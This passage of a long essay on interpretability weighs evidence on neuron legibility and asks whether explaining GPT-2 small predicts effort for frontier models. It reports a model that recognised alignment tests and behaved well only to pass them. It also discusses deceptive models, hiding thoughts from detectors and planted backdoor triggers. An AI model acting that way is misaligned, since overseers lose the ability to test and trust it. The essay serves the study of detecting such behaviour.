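The figure for whole neurons would be lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of neurons, and those two jobs could be unrelated. Someone trying to explain the model can handle this by treating the poles separately, but that doubles the number of things to describe.

The 2023 figures were far worse. Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to label neurons automatically, and about 1.7% of them counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model at Anthropic. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their scale, meaning the rater could not think of any hypothesis about it.

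The model, the tools and the criterion all changed between the 1.7% and 90% results, so the rise does not measure how much easier neurons became to understand. OpenAI scored how well a short label predicted a neuron's activity. The criterion in the Qwen audits is whether the texts that activate a pole have one main thing in common, which is easier to satisfy.

### Recursive generalization and where to set the threshold

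Whether a neuron has one job depends on what counts as a single job. Cammarata attributes most cases where a neuron appears to mix unrelated jobs to recursive generalization, in which the neuron acquires new jobs during training that are related to its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

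Such a history explains why the jobs share a neuron, but a complete explanation still has to list them. People can also easily find a connection between any two things after the fact. The claim would be more convincing if people could predict a neuron's next job before seeing it, or if raters could distinguish sets of texts from the same neuron from random mixtures without being told which were which.

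The share also depends on how strongly a neuron must respond to count as active. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata finds that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples are small. The share of neurons with a single function also varies with depth in the network and with whether, for example, the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing. Cammarata presents the 90% figure as a rough indication rather than a measurement, and included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

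Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. That was fair in October, but two groups published more systematic tests in November.

### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 35 billion parameters. At each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%, so most of the neurons' contribution comes from the few that are strongly active.

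They then looked for each neuron's modes, meaning the distinct jobs it does. For each text, they traced which earlier neurons had activated the neuron and which later neurons used its output, then grouped texts with similar connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do several unrelated jobs.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways.

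| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection: does the neuron fire in this passage or in random text? | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation: how active is it at each token? | Recovers 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered |
| Synthesis: write a text that activates it | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

Detection is the weakest of the three. Suppose that a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and that the judge is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, along with about 5,000 in which it doesn't, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be correct. High accuracy against random text therefore shows that a description has the right general subject, but not that it is precise.

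The simulation result is more impressive given how badly Pythia-160M performed when other researchers simulated its transcoder features from written descriptions. But that experiment replaced a whole layer, while the 73% figure comes from ablating neurons one at a time and applies only where they are strongly active. Small errors in each neuron could add up if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

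At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so anyone tracing connections can use one description of a neuron's output for many of the layers that receive it. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

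The 1% is not directly comparable with the 90%. The Llama neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts counts as contributing one concept when judged by what it adds, but as having two functions when judged by the texts that activate it. An automatic description of when it is active did not mention "John".

Neurons also work reasonably well as units for circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. If so, researchers may not need to train a sparse autoencoder before tracing a circuit.

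There are also theoretical reasons to expect readable neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the MLPs, because compression is much more necessary in the stream and compressing everywhere would produce too much interference. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the stream has only 768 dimensions to carry the output of 36,864 neurons. Linsefors also points out that parameter decomposition yielded fewer active MLP pieces than there are neurons, although a model that packed extra features into its neurons should require more.

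### How many neurons each prediction needs

These studies don't show how legibility changes with size, since each concentrated on one model or a few. The most direct test of size is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), though it measures sparsity rather than meaning. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and counts the neurons that must stay on at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's study.

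The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of dense models (those without experts). In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. The last column of the table shows that rise as the exponent a from the effort formula, calculated using the nominal parameter counts.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Equivalent a |
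|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 0.43 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 0.24 |

In every family, the number of neurons needed for one prediction grew more slowly than the number of parameters. This is mildly good news for explaining single predictions of large models, but the absolute numbers are daunting. A person reading one neuron description a minute would need about 4,800 hours to read those for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. A complete explanation would also have to cover all the different neurons the model needs across all its inputs, and these counts don't measure how many there are.

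If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts the loss by 10%, as in the earlier example, a 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to training the model with only about 54% of its compute. A stricter limit on the rise in loss would require more neurons, and the weak activations that Goodfire discarded may support many of the rare skills that separate a large model from a smaller one.

Goodfire's choice of model probably made neurons look sparser than they are in general. Its figure for the share of active neurons kept, 7.8%, leaves out the shared expert, which runs on every token. According to inneratom-ai, including that expert raises the share to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or to 12% if all the neurons are selected from a single pool.

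Expert neurons can also look more selective than they are because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The effect may be smaller in Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on token identity.

### Whether GPT-2 small is unusually hard

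If newer and larger models have more legible neurons, GPT-2 small may be a misleading yardstick. It differs from them in size, age and activation function, any of which could affect how legible its neurons are.

The evidence is clearest for model size. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 14,000 neurons per token, or 37.9% of its total, so it must have about 37,000, almost exactly as many as GPT-2 small. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, more than a third of its neurons matter for each token, which makes it harder to isolate the few that explain a particular behaviour. GPT-2 small would still be far easier to explain in absolute terms, because it would have a twentieth as many neurons to account for as the largest Gemma 3 model.

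The activation function may also affect how hard a model is to explain. A GPT-2 small neuron is never strongly negative, so in effect it uses only one sign. A gated neuron can separate two functions by giving each its own sign, whereas a GPT-2 small neuron would have to use the same sign for both. This is only a conjecture, and it could be wrong if most gated neurons also use just one sign, like the "John" neuron, which contributes only when it is negative.

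The argument that older models can be harder to explain rests on InceptionV1, whose outdated architecture made its deep layers look hopeless until ordinary improvements fixed them. Language models have changed a good deal since GPT-2 small was released in 2019. The programs that Hayes and colleagues used to imitate attention heads also fitted a newer Llama model with about 3 billion parameters better than they fitted GPT-2 small.

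Within the GPT-2 family, however, larger models do not look easier to explain. Gurnee and colleagues found a smaller share of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, and the neurons that OpenAI struggled to label in 2023 apparently came from the largest GPT-2. This suggests that the difficulty was due more to architecture, training or weak tools than to small size, though a neuron can be interpretable without recurring in separately trained copies of the model.

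Researchers could settle this by applying the methods of 2026 to GPT-2 small and comparing its neurons with Qwen's. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so this would be a small job by current standards. If most of them were legible, then weak tools caused much of the past difficulty, and the slow progress of earlier years would be a poor guide to future progress. If only a few were, GPT-2 small would be harder to explain neuron by neuron than the models people want to extrapolate to. Either result would weaken the yardstick argument, provided the findings on newer models hold up. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

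### A legible neuron and an explained network

Even with a perfect description of every neuron, someone would still have to work out how the neurons combine in order to explain the network. Cammarata has acknowledged that how much these combinations matter is an open question. In GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit, for example, Hanna and colleagues could see which years individual neurons favoured but not how the MLPs set the cutoff.

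The neuron studies also leave out attention, which is involved in many of the unexplained interactions in GPT-2 small. A description of a neuron does not explain why an attention head moved the information that activated the neuron from one token to another. If Linsefors is right that features still overlap in the residual stream, researchers also have to separate real connections between neurons from interference, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

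Much of the disagreement is over this distinction. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. His figure and the claim that 90% of poles have one main job could both be roughly right about different things, since the Alignment Research Center applies a standard by which even a network with 432 parameters remains unexplained. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall outlook for interpretability. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far.

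The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire. Goodfire therefore has a commercial stake in how people receive these results, which makes Anthropic's partly similar findings more valuable.

Legible neurons can be useful before anyone has explained the whole network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons worked better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further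 training had hidden in a model.

The descriptions may fail on unusual text, however. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in new situations better than reading the prompt does. testingthewaters suggests trying the neuron descriptions on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, on tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and on prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A neuron with one function in ordinary text may have others in these cases, where people most need to know what a model will do.

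## What the record on GPT-2 small implies for frontier models

People who agree on how little of GPT-2 small anyone has explained still disagree about what that implies for frontier models, mostly because they doubt different premises of the yardstick argument. The table shows how the estimated effort needed to explain Kimi K3 changes when each premise is changed on its own. The estimates assume, for illustration, that researchers have spent 100 person-years on GPT-2 small and explained a twentieth of it.

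| Premise | Illustrative change | Effort for Kimi K3 (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| All as stated | None | 45 million |
| Researchers have spent much effort on GPT-2 small | Only 10 of the 100 person-years went into explaining it | 4.5 million |
| They have explained only a small share of it | They have explained half | 4.5 million |
| The work grows in proportion to parameters | It grows in proportion to attention heads | 124,000 |
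| Methods and pace stay the same | Work becomes 1,000 times faster | 45,000 |

A thousand people could put in 10,000 person-years over a decade, so none of these changes is enough alone. A higher estimate of the share of GPT-2 small explained could cut the total by at most a factor of 20, because the share can't exceed 100%. Faster methods have no such limit, and a 4,500-fold speed-up would be enough by itself. If the work grew only with the number of heads, a 12-fold speed-up would be enough.

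### Too complex to explain

The AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie used the indirect-object circuit as evidence against reverse engineering in a public discussion with Lucius Bushnaq in September 2023. Segerie thought the study was excellent, which made its result more discouraging. The rule for choosing "Mary" fits in a sentence, but the circuit is huge, accounts for only part of the model's performance and covers only the choice between two names.

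Segerie also expected language to be much harder to explain than modular addition. Linguists have worked hard to describe language, but their descriptions always have exceptions, as does his example, the definition of a human as a featherless biped. When researchers looked inside the chess program AlphaZero, they found concepts that players already knew, such as whether a piece can take the queen, but no new ones.

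Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more generally in AI Frontiers that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and that scientists rarely explain such systems part by part. Meteorologists, for example, do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, the model probably never needed to be so large. A compressed explanation would also omit the rare cases, where the risks often lie.

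The point about rare cases is a good one, because an explanation of GPT-2 small could omit dozens of rare behaviours with hardly any effect on its average loss. But a complete explanation can be too long for anyone to hold in mind, as an operating system is, and still let people follow and check any part of it. The comparison with weather also overlooks that interpretability researchers can read every number in a network and rerun it with one of them changed, which no meteorologist can do with the atmosphere. And some networks are larger than they need to be. The one that does clock arithmetic uses 227,000 parameters for a calculation that takes a few lines of trigonometry.

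Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past failures. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers randomized some of the model's layers. In the language model BERT, the sentences that most activated one neuron had a clear theme, but the theme disappeared in a different set of texts. These failures are good reasons to distrust untested explanations, but they are weaker evidence that no explanation exists, because a bad tool would fail even if there were one to find.

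Segerie and Hendrycks accept all the premises of the yardstick argument. The complexity of models gives them a reason to believe the premise about methods, because even a much better tool cannot find a short explanation that doesn't exist. They should change their minds if readable code replaced most of GPT-2 small, took up far less space than the weights, scored well when measured by training compute, and worked on rare text. If the code failed on rare text, it would confirm what Hendrycks and Hiscott say about compression.

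### The wrong units

Bushnaq agreed with Segerie that almost none of the published work had found out how a model really does something. He accepted only modular addition as an exception. But he blamed this on researchers' choice of which parts to study.

He compared their work to reverse-engineering a laptop from a record of its transistors. Many programs use the same transistors, so trying to find the one for the web browser would fail. Working out how transistor states correspond to program instructions would reveal separate programs, made of functions that can mostly be understood one at a time. On this view, the indirect-object circuit is large and untidy because attention heads are the wrong units. Cammarata has since argued almost the reverse, that a network's neurons are the parts that can be understood, and that weak tools and the flawed architecture of an old image model had hidden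 this.

The comparison does not show that better units exist, so Bushnaq argues for them from the fact that language models generalise, meaning they can predict text they have never seen. A polynomial with 175 billion adjustable numbers, as many as GPT-3 has, could fit its training text but would fail on new text, because it would be little more than a lookup table. According to learning theory, a fitted function that keeps working on new data must have a description shorter than the data. A network that generalises despite having more parameters than data points must therefore have a description shorter than its weights.

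Bushnaq finds further support in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. A standard formula, the Bayesian information criterion, penalises a model for complexity by

k ln n

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of data points. The formula assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different function. In neural networks, many settings give the same function. If the best settings form a surface with m dimensions instead of a single point, the penalty falls to roughly

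(k − m) ln n

as if the network had m fewer parameters. Bushnaq says that training tends to find solutions for which this effective number is far below the real one.

The first part of this argument does not apply to GPT-2 small. WebText contained about 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens, which is about 80 per parameter. The weights are already far shorter than the data, so the model could generalise without having a description shorter than its weights. The argument from singular learning theory could still apply, but we would need an estimate of m for GPT-2 small to know how much shorter the description might be.

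Segerie called the generalisation argument one of the best he had heard that interpretability is feasible, but he objected that a short description might still be impossible for a person to understand. Bushnaq acknowledged that he was making a leap of faith in expecting the description to look like a step-by-step algorithm.

### Memorised knowledge

Memorised facts are the clearest exception to the generalisation argument. Segerie gave the example of chess players who memorise endgames. Bushnaq replied that stored facts are the easy part, and that researchers could set them aside, like the contents of a hard disk, and explain how the model determines what to look up.

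A rough calculation supports him on length. By the earlier illustrative estimate, GPT-2 small's MLPs could hold about 2.3 million associations. If each one links two tokens to a third, it takes about 47 bits to write down, and the whole list takes about 108 million bits. That is less than 3% of the 4 billion bits in the model's weights. No one could read the whole list, but a complete explanation that included it could still be far shorter than the weights.

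Understanding how a network stores facts has been harder than the comparison with a hard disk suggests. In July 2026 Bushnaq and others challenged readers to write the weights of a small MLP by hand so that it memorises random labels for pairs of tokens. At 90% accuracy, a trained network held 9.7 times as many facts as their own handwritten network of the same size. When they wrote only the first half of the weights and trained the rest, the fully trained network still held 3.5 times as many. The handwritten network marked a label by keeping certain neurons inactive, whereas trained networks seem to use patterns of active neurons.

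One of the organisers later reported that AI agents had found handwritten solutions that seemed to hold as many facts as trained networks. The agents were still looking for one whose internals resembled a trained network's, so how trained networks store facts remained unexplained even in this simple case. The organisers also do not assume that language models have a clean boundary between stored facts and general mechanisms. Without one, researchers cannot simply set the facts aside, as Bushnaq suggested in 2023.

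Bushnaq rejects the premise that methods will stay the same. On his view, the work may also grow with the length of the model's shortest description rather than its parameter count. If he is right only about methods, the conclusion depends on how much the right units would speed up the work, which nobody knows.

He has since tried to find those units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of parameter decomposition. In June 2026 Bushnaq reported that changing one number in the decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model destroyed its ability to predict German. That part of the decomposition evidently matters for German, but removing an ability is much easier than explaining how it works.

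Decomposing all of GPT-2 small would be a fair test of Bushnaq's explanation that progress in earlier years was slow mostly because of a poor choice of units. The explanation would hold up if the pieces turned out to be few and simple, and people could describe how they interact. It would look much weaker if the interactions were as hard to describe as those between neurons.

### Early progress

Leo Gao thinks researchers have come a long way since the indirect-object circuit of 2022 and are not close to the limit. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares the field with AI capabilities research, which advanced very quickly even though nobody could define general intelligence. Researchers only needed measures they could keep improving on, and interpretability has plenty of those. Gao also expects progress to speed up, because people who fully understood small models might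 find recurring patterns in them and use those to make their methods more efficient.

Gao proposes training new models to be readable, first an interpretable GPT-1 and then an interpretable GPT-2. Google DeepMind's interpretability team sees no sign that such training will become cheap enough for frontier models, and Gao expects it to help with frontier models mainly by teaching researchers what to look for. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but argues that the attempt is worth the risk because the benefits of success would be large.

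Gao rejects the premise that methods will stay the same, and partly rejects the premise about effort, since few researchers have aimed for rigorous, complete explanations. Accepting only the objection about effort still leaves the estimate in the table at millions of person-years, which is too many to be feasible. Gao should become less optimistic if a serious attempt at an interpretable GPT-1 still scored zero on the strictest tests, or if its lessons did not help researchers explain the original GPT-2 small.

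Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a bolder forecast in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei based his forecast on the pace of recent work. A year earlier, nobody could trace the steps in a language model's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it.

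Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the company had found at most 3%. But this percentage is a poor measure of how much of the model anyone could explain, because the number of features depends partly on the size of the dictionary used to find them.

Amodei also forecasts something less than complete reverse engineering. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without explaining every cell, and an "MRI for AI" could succeed while most of a model remained unexplained. He rejects the premise that the pace will stay the same, but his forecast could hold even if the yardstick argument is right about complete explanations. A more relevant test would be whether tools that detect problems in GPT-2 small also detect them in larger models.

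Amodei has since become more worried about time. In 2025 he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and hoped that chip export controls would gain a year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he believes that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still included how well people can look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they lose control of it. He can consistently believe that interpretability is advancing quickly and that it may arrive too late.

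### Completeness as the wrong target

According to Wiblin, by mid-2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, considered the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. In December the team announced that it had changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it and trying the simplest methods first.

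They still consider near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach, though they do not rule it out. Some of their reasons are familiar from GPT-2 small. Self-repair makes ablation results misleading, and dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of going away. The team's larger dictionaries captured new concepts that had previously been part of the error, so the error was not just noise.

Frontier models also pose difficulties that hardly arise in GPT-2 small. A frontier model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, use tools and respond to the results before it finishes a task. Even with a complete account of how it chooses each token, researchers would still have to explain how those choices add up to a plan. An extrapolation from GPT-2 small based only on the number of parts leaves out this work.

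The team broadly thinks that networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also help performance. Interpretability has succeeded mostly on the clear structure. This fits GPT-2 small, where researchers found a recognisable method for choosing "Mary" but made little progress on the many small adjustments that affect ordinary predictions.

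Nanda's team takes its main example of what partial understanding can do from Anthropic. When the company ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations for awareness of being tested, then subtracted it. The rate rose to about 8%. They did this without knowing in any detail how the model recognises a test. The direction may also have carried some concept of misbehaviour, which would have caused part of the rise, but Nanda's team doubts it.

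Critics think the team has given up too early. One commenter argued that researchers who plan for results within ten years will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton could not have predicted what his mechanics would be used for. Another replied that most progress comes from more modest, practical work. The team thinks some researchers should continue ambitious reverse engineering, but wants fewer to choose it by default.

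Nanda's team accepts the yardstick argument but denies that safety depends on its conclusion. Even if the argument failed, the team would still judge reverse engineering by its practical results. A full account of GPT-2 small should therefore impress them only if it helped people predict or change the model's behaviour better than simpler methods do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says explicitly that a smaller approximation error would not be enough.

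### What completeness would add to a safety claim

Partial understanding of a model is often enough to show that it has a problem, but showing that it has none is much harder, because a problem may be in the part nobody has explained. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment uncovered bad behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, but if the rate of bad behaviour had stayed at 0%, the researchers could not have concluded that the model was safe.

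Testing behaviour alone has the same weakness. Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. A deceptive model would give reassuring answers, and it might behave badly only in situations its testers never thought to try. Gao adds that nobody can know when a safety measure will stop working without knowing why it works.

Tools based on partial understanding can also mislead. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh warns that a system trained to put a model's thoughts into words may invent them. He argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* warned that training a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts may produce a model that hides them from the detector. Someone who understood the cause of those thoughts could correct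 it directly.

Even a complete and accurate list of a model's parts might not show that the model could lie, because every label on it could be harmless. Segerie suggested that deception could be spread so widely through a network that no part of it is deceptive. Bushnaq agreed that there may be no lying component. A model needs to predict how people will react to hold a polite conversation, and it could use the same parts to deceive them. Segerie made the same point about a function that recognises guns, which would be useful for both attack and self-defence.

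To rule out deception, researchers would have to know how a model's parts work together on every input, including untested ones. They are far from knowing this about GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues found that the model uses several different circuits even for sentences of one type, depending on the order of the names. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asked whether researchers might explain a model on each small region of possible inputs without ever finding one explanation that covers them all. In that case, they could identify many correct circuits and still know little about how the model handles an input outside the regions they had explained.

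Bushnaq hopes full understanding will show researchers what a goal is inside a network, in mathematical terms, so that they can then work out which kinds of training produce which goals. They could then build safer models instead of searching finished ones for signs of deception. GPT-2 small is a poor model for this research because it has trouble staying on topic and so is unlikely to have goals worth studying.

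Nanda accepts that interpretability will not provide guarantees. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, and wants to combine many such methods, each adding some confidence. If people could be fairly sure that early systems were not sabotaging their work, they might use those systems to help check the next generation. He was unsure whether this would work but did not think it was doomed.

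Researchers could use GPT-2 small to test how much a more complete explanation of a model helps in detecting hidden behaviour. One group could train several copies, giving some of them a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase. A second group would then try to identify the altered copies, using the best available explanation of the original model. Anthropic has run similar exercises on larger models, and several teams found the planted problem, some with the help of interpretability tools. But those teams knew there was a problem to find. Including unaltered copies would test whether an explanation can also support the harder claim that a model has no hidden behaviour.
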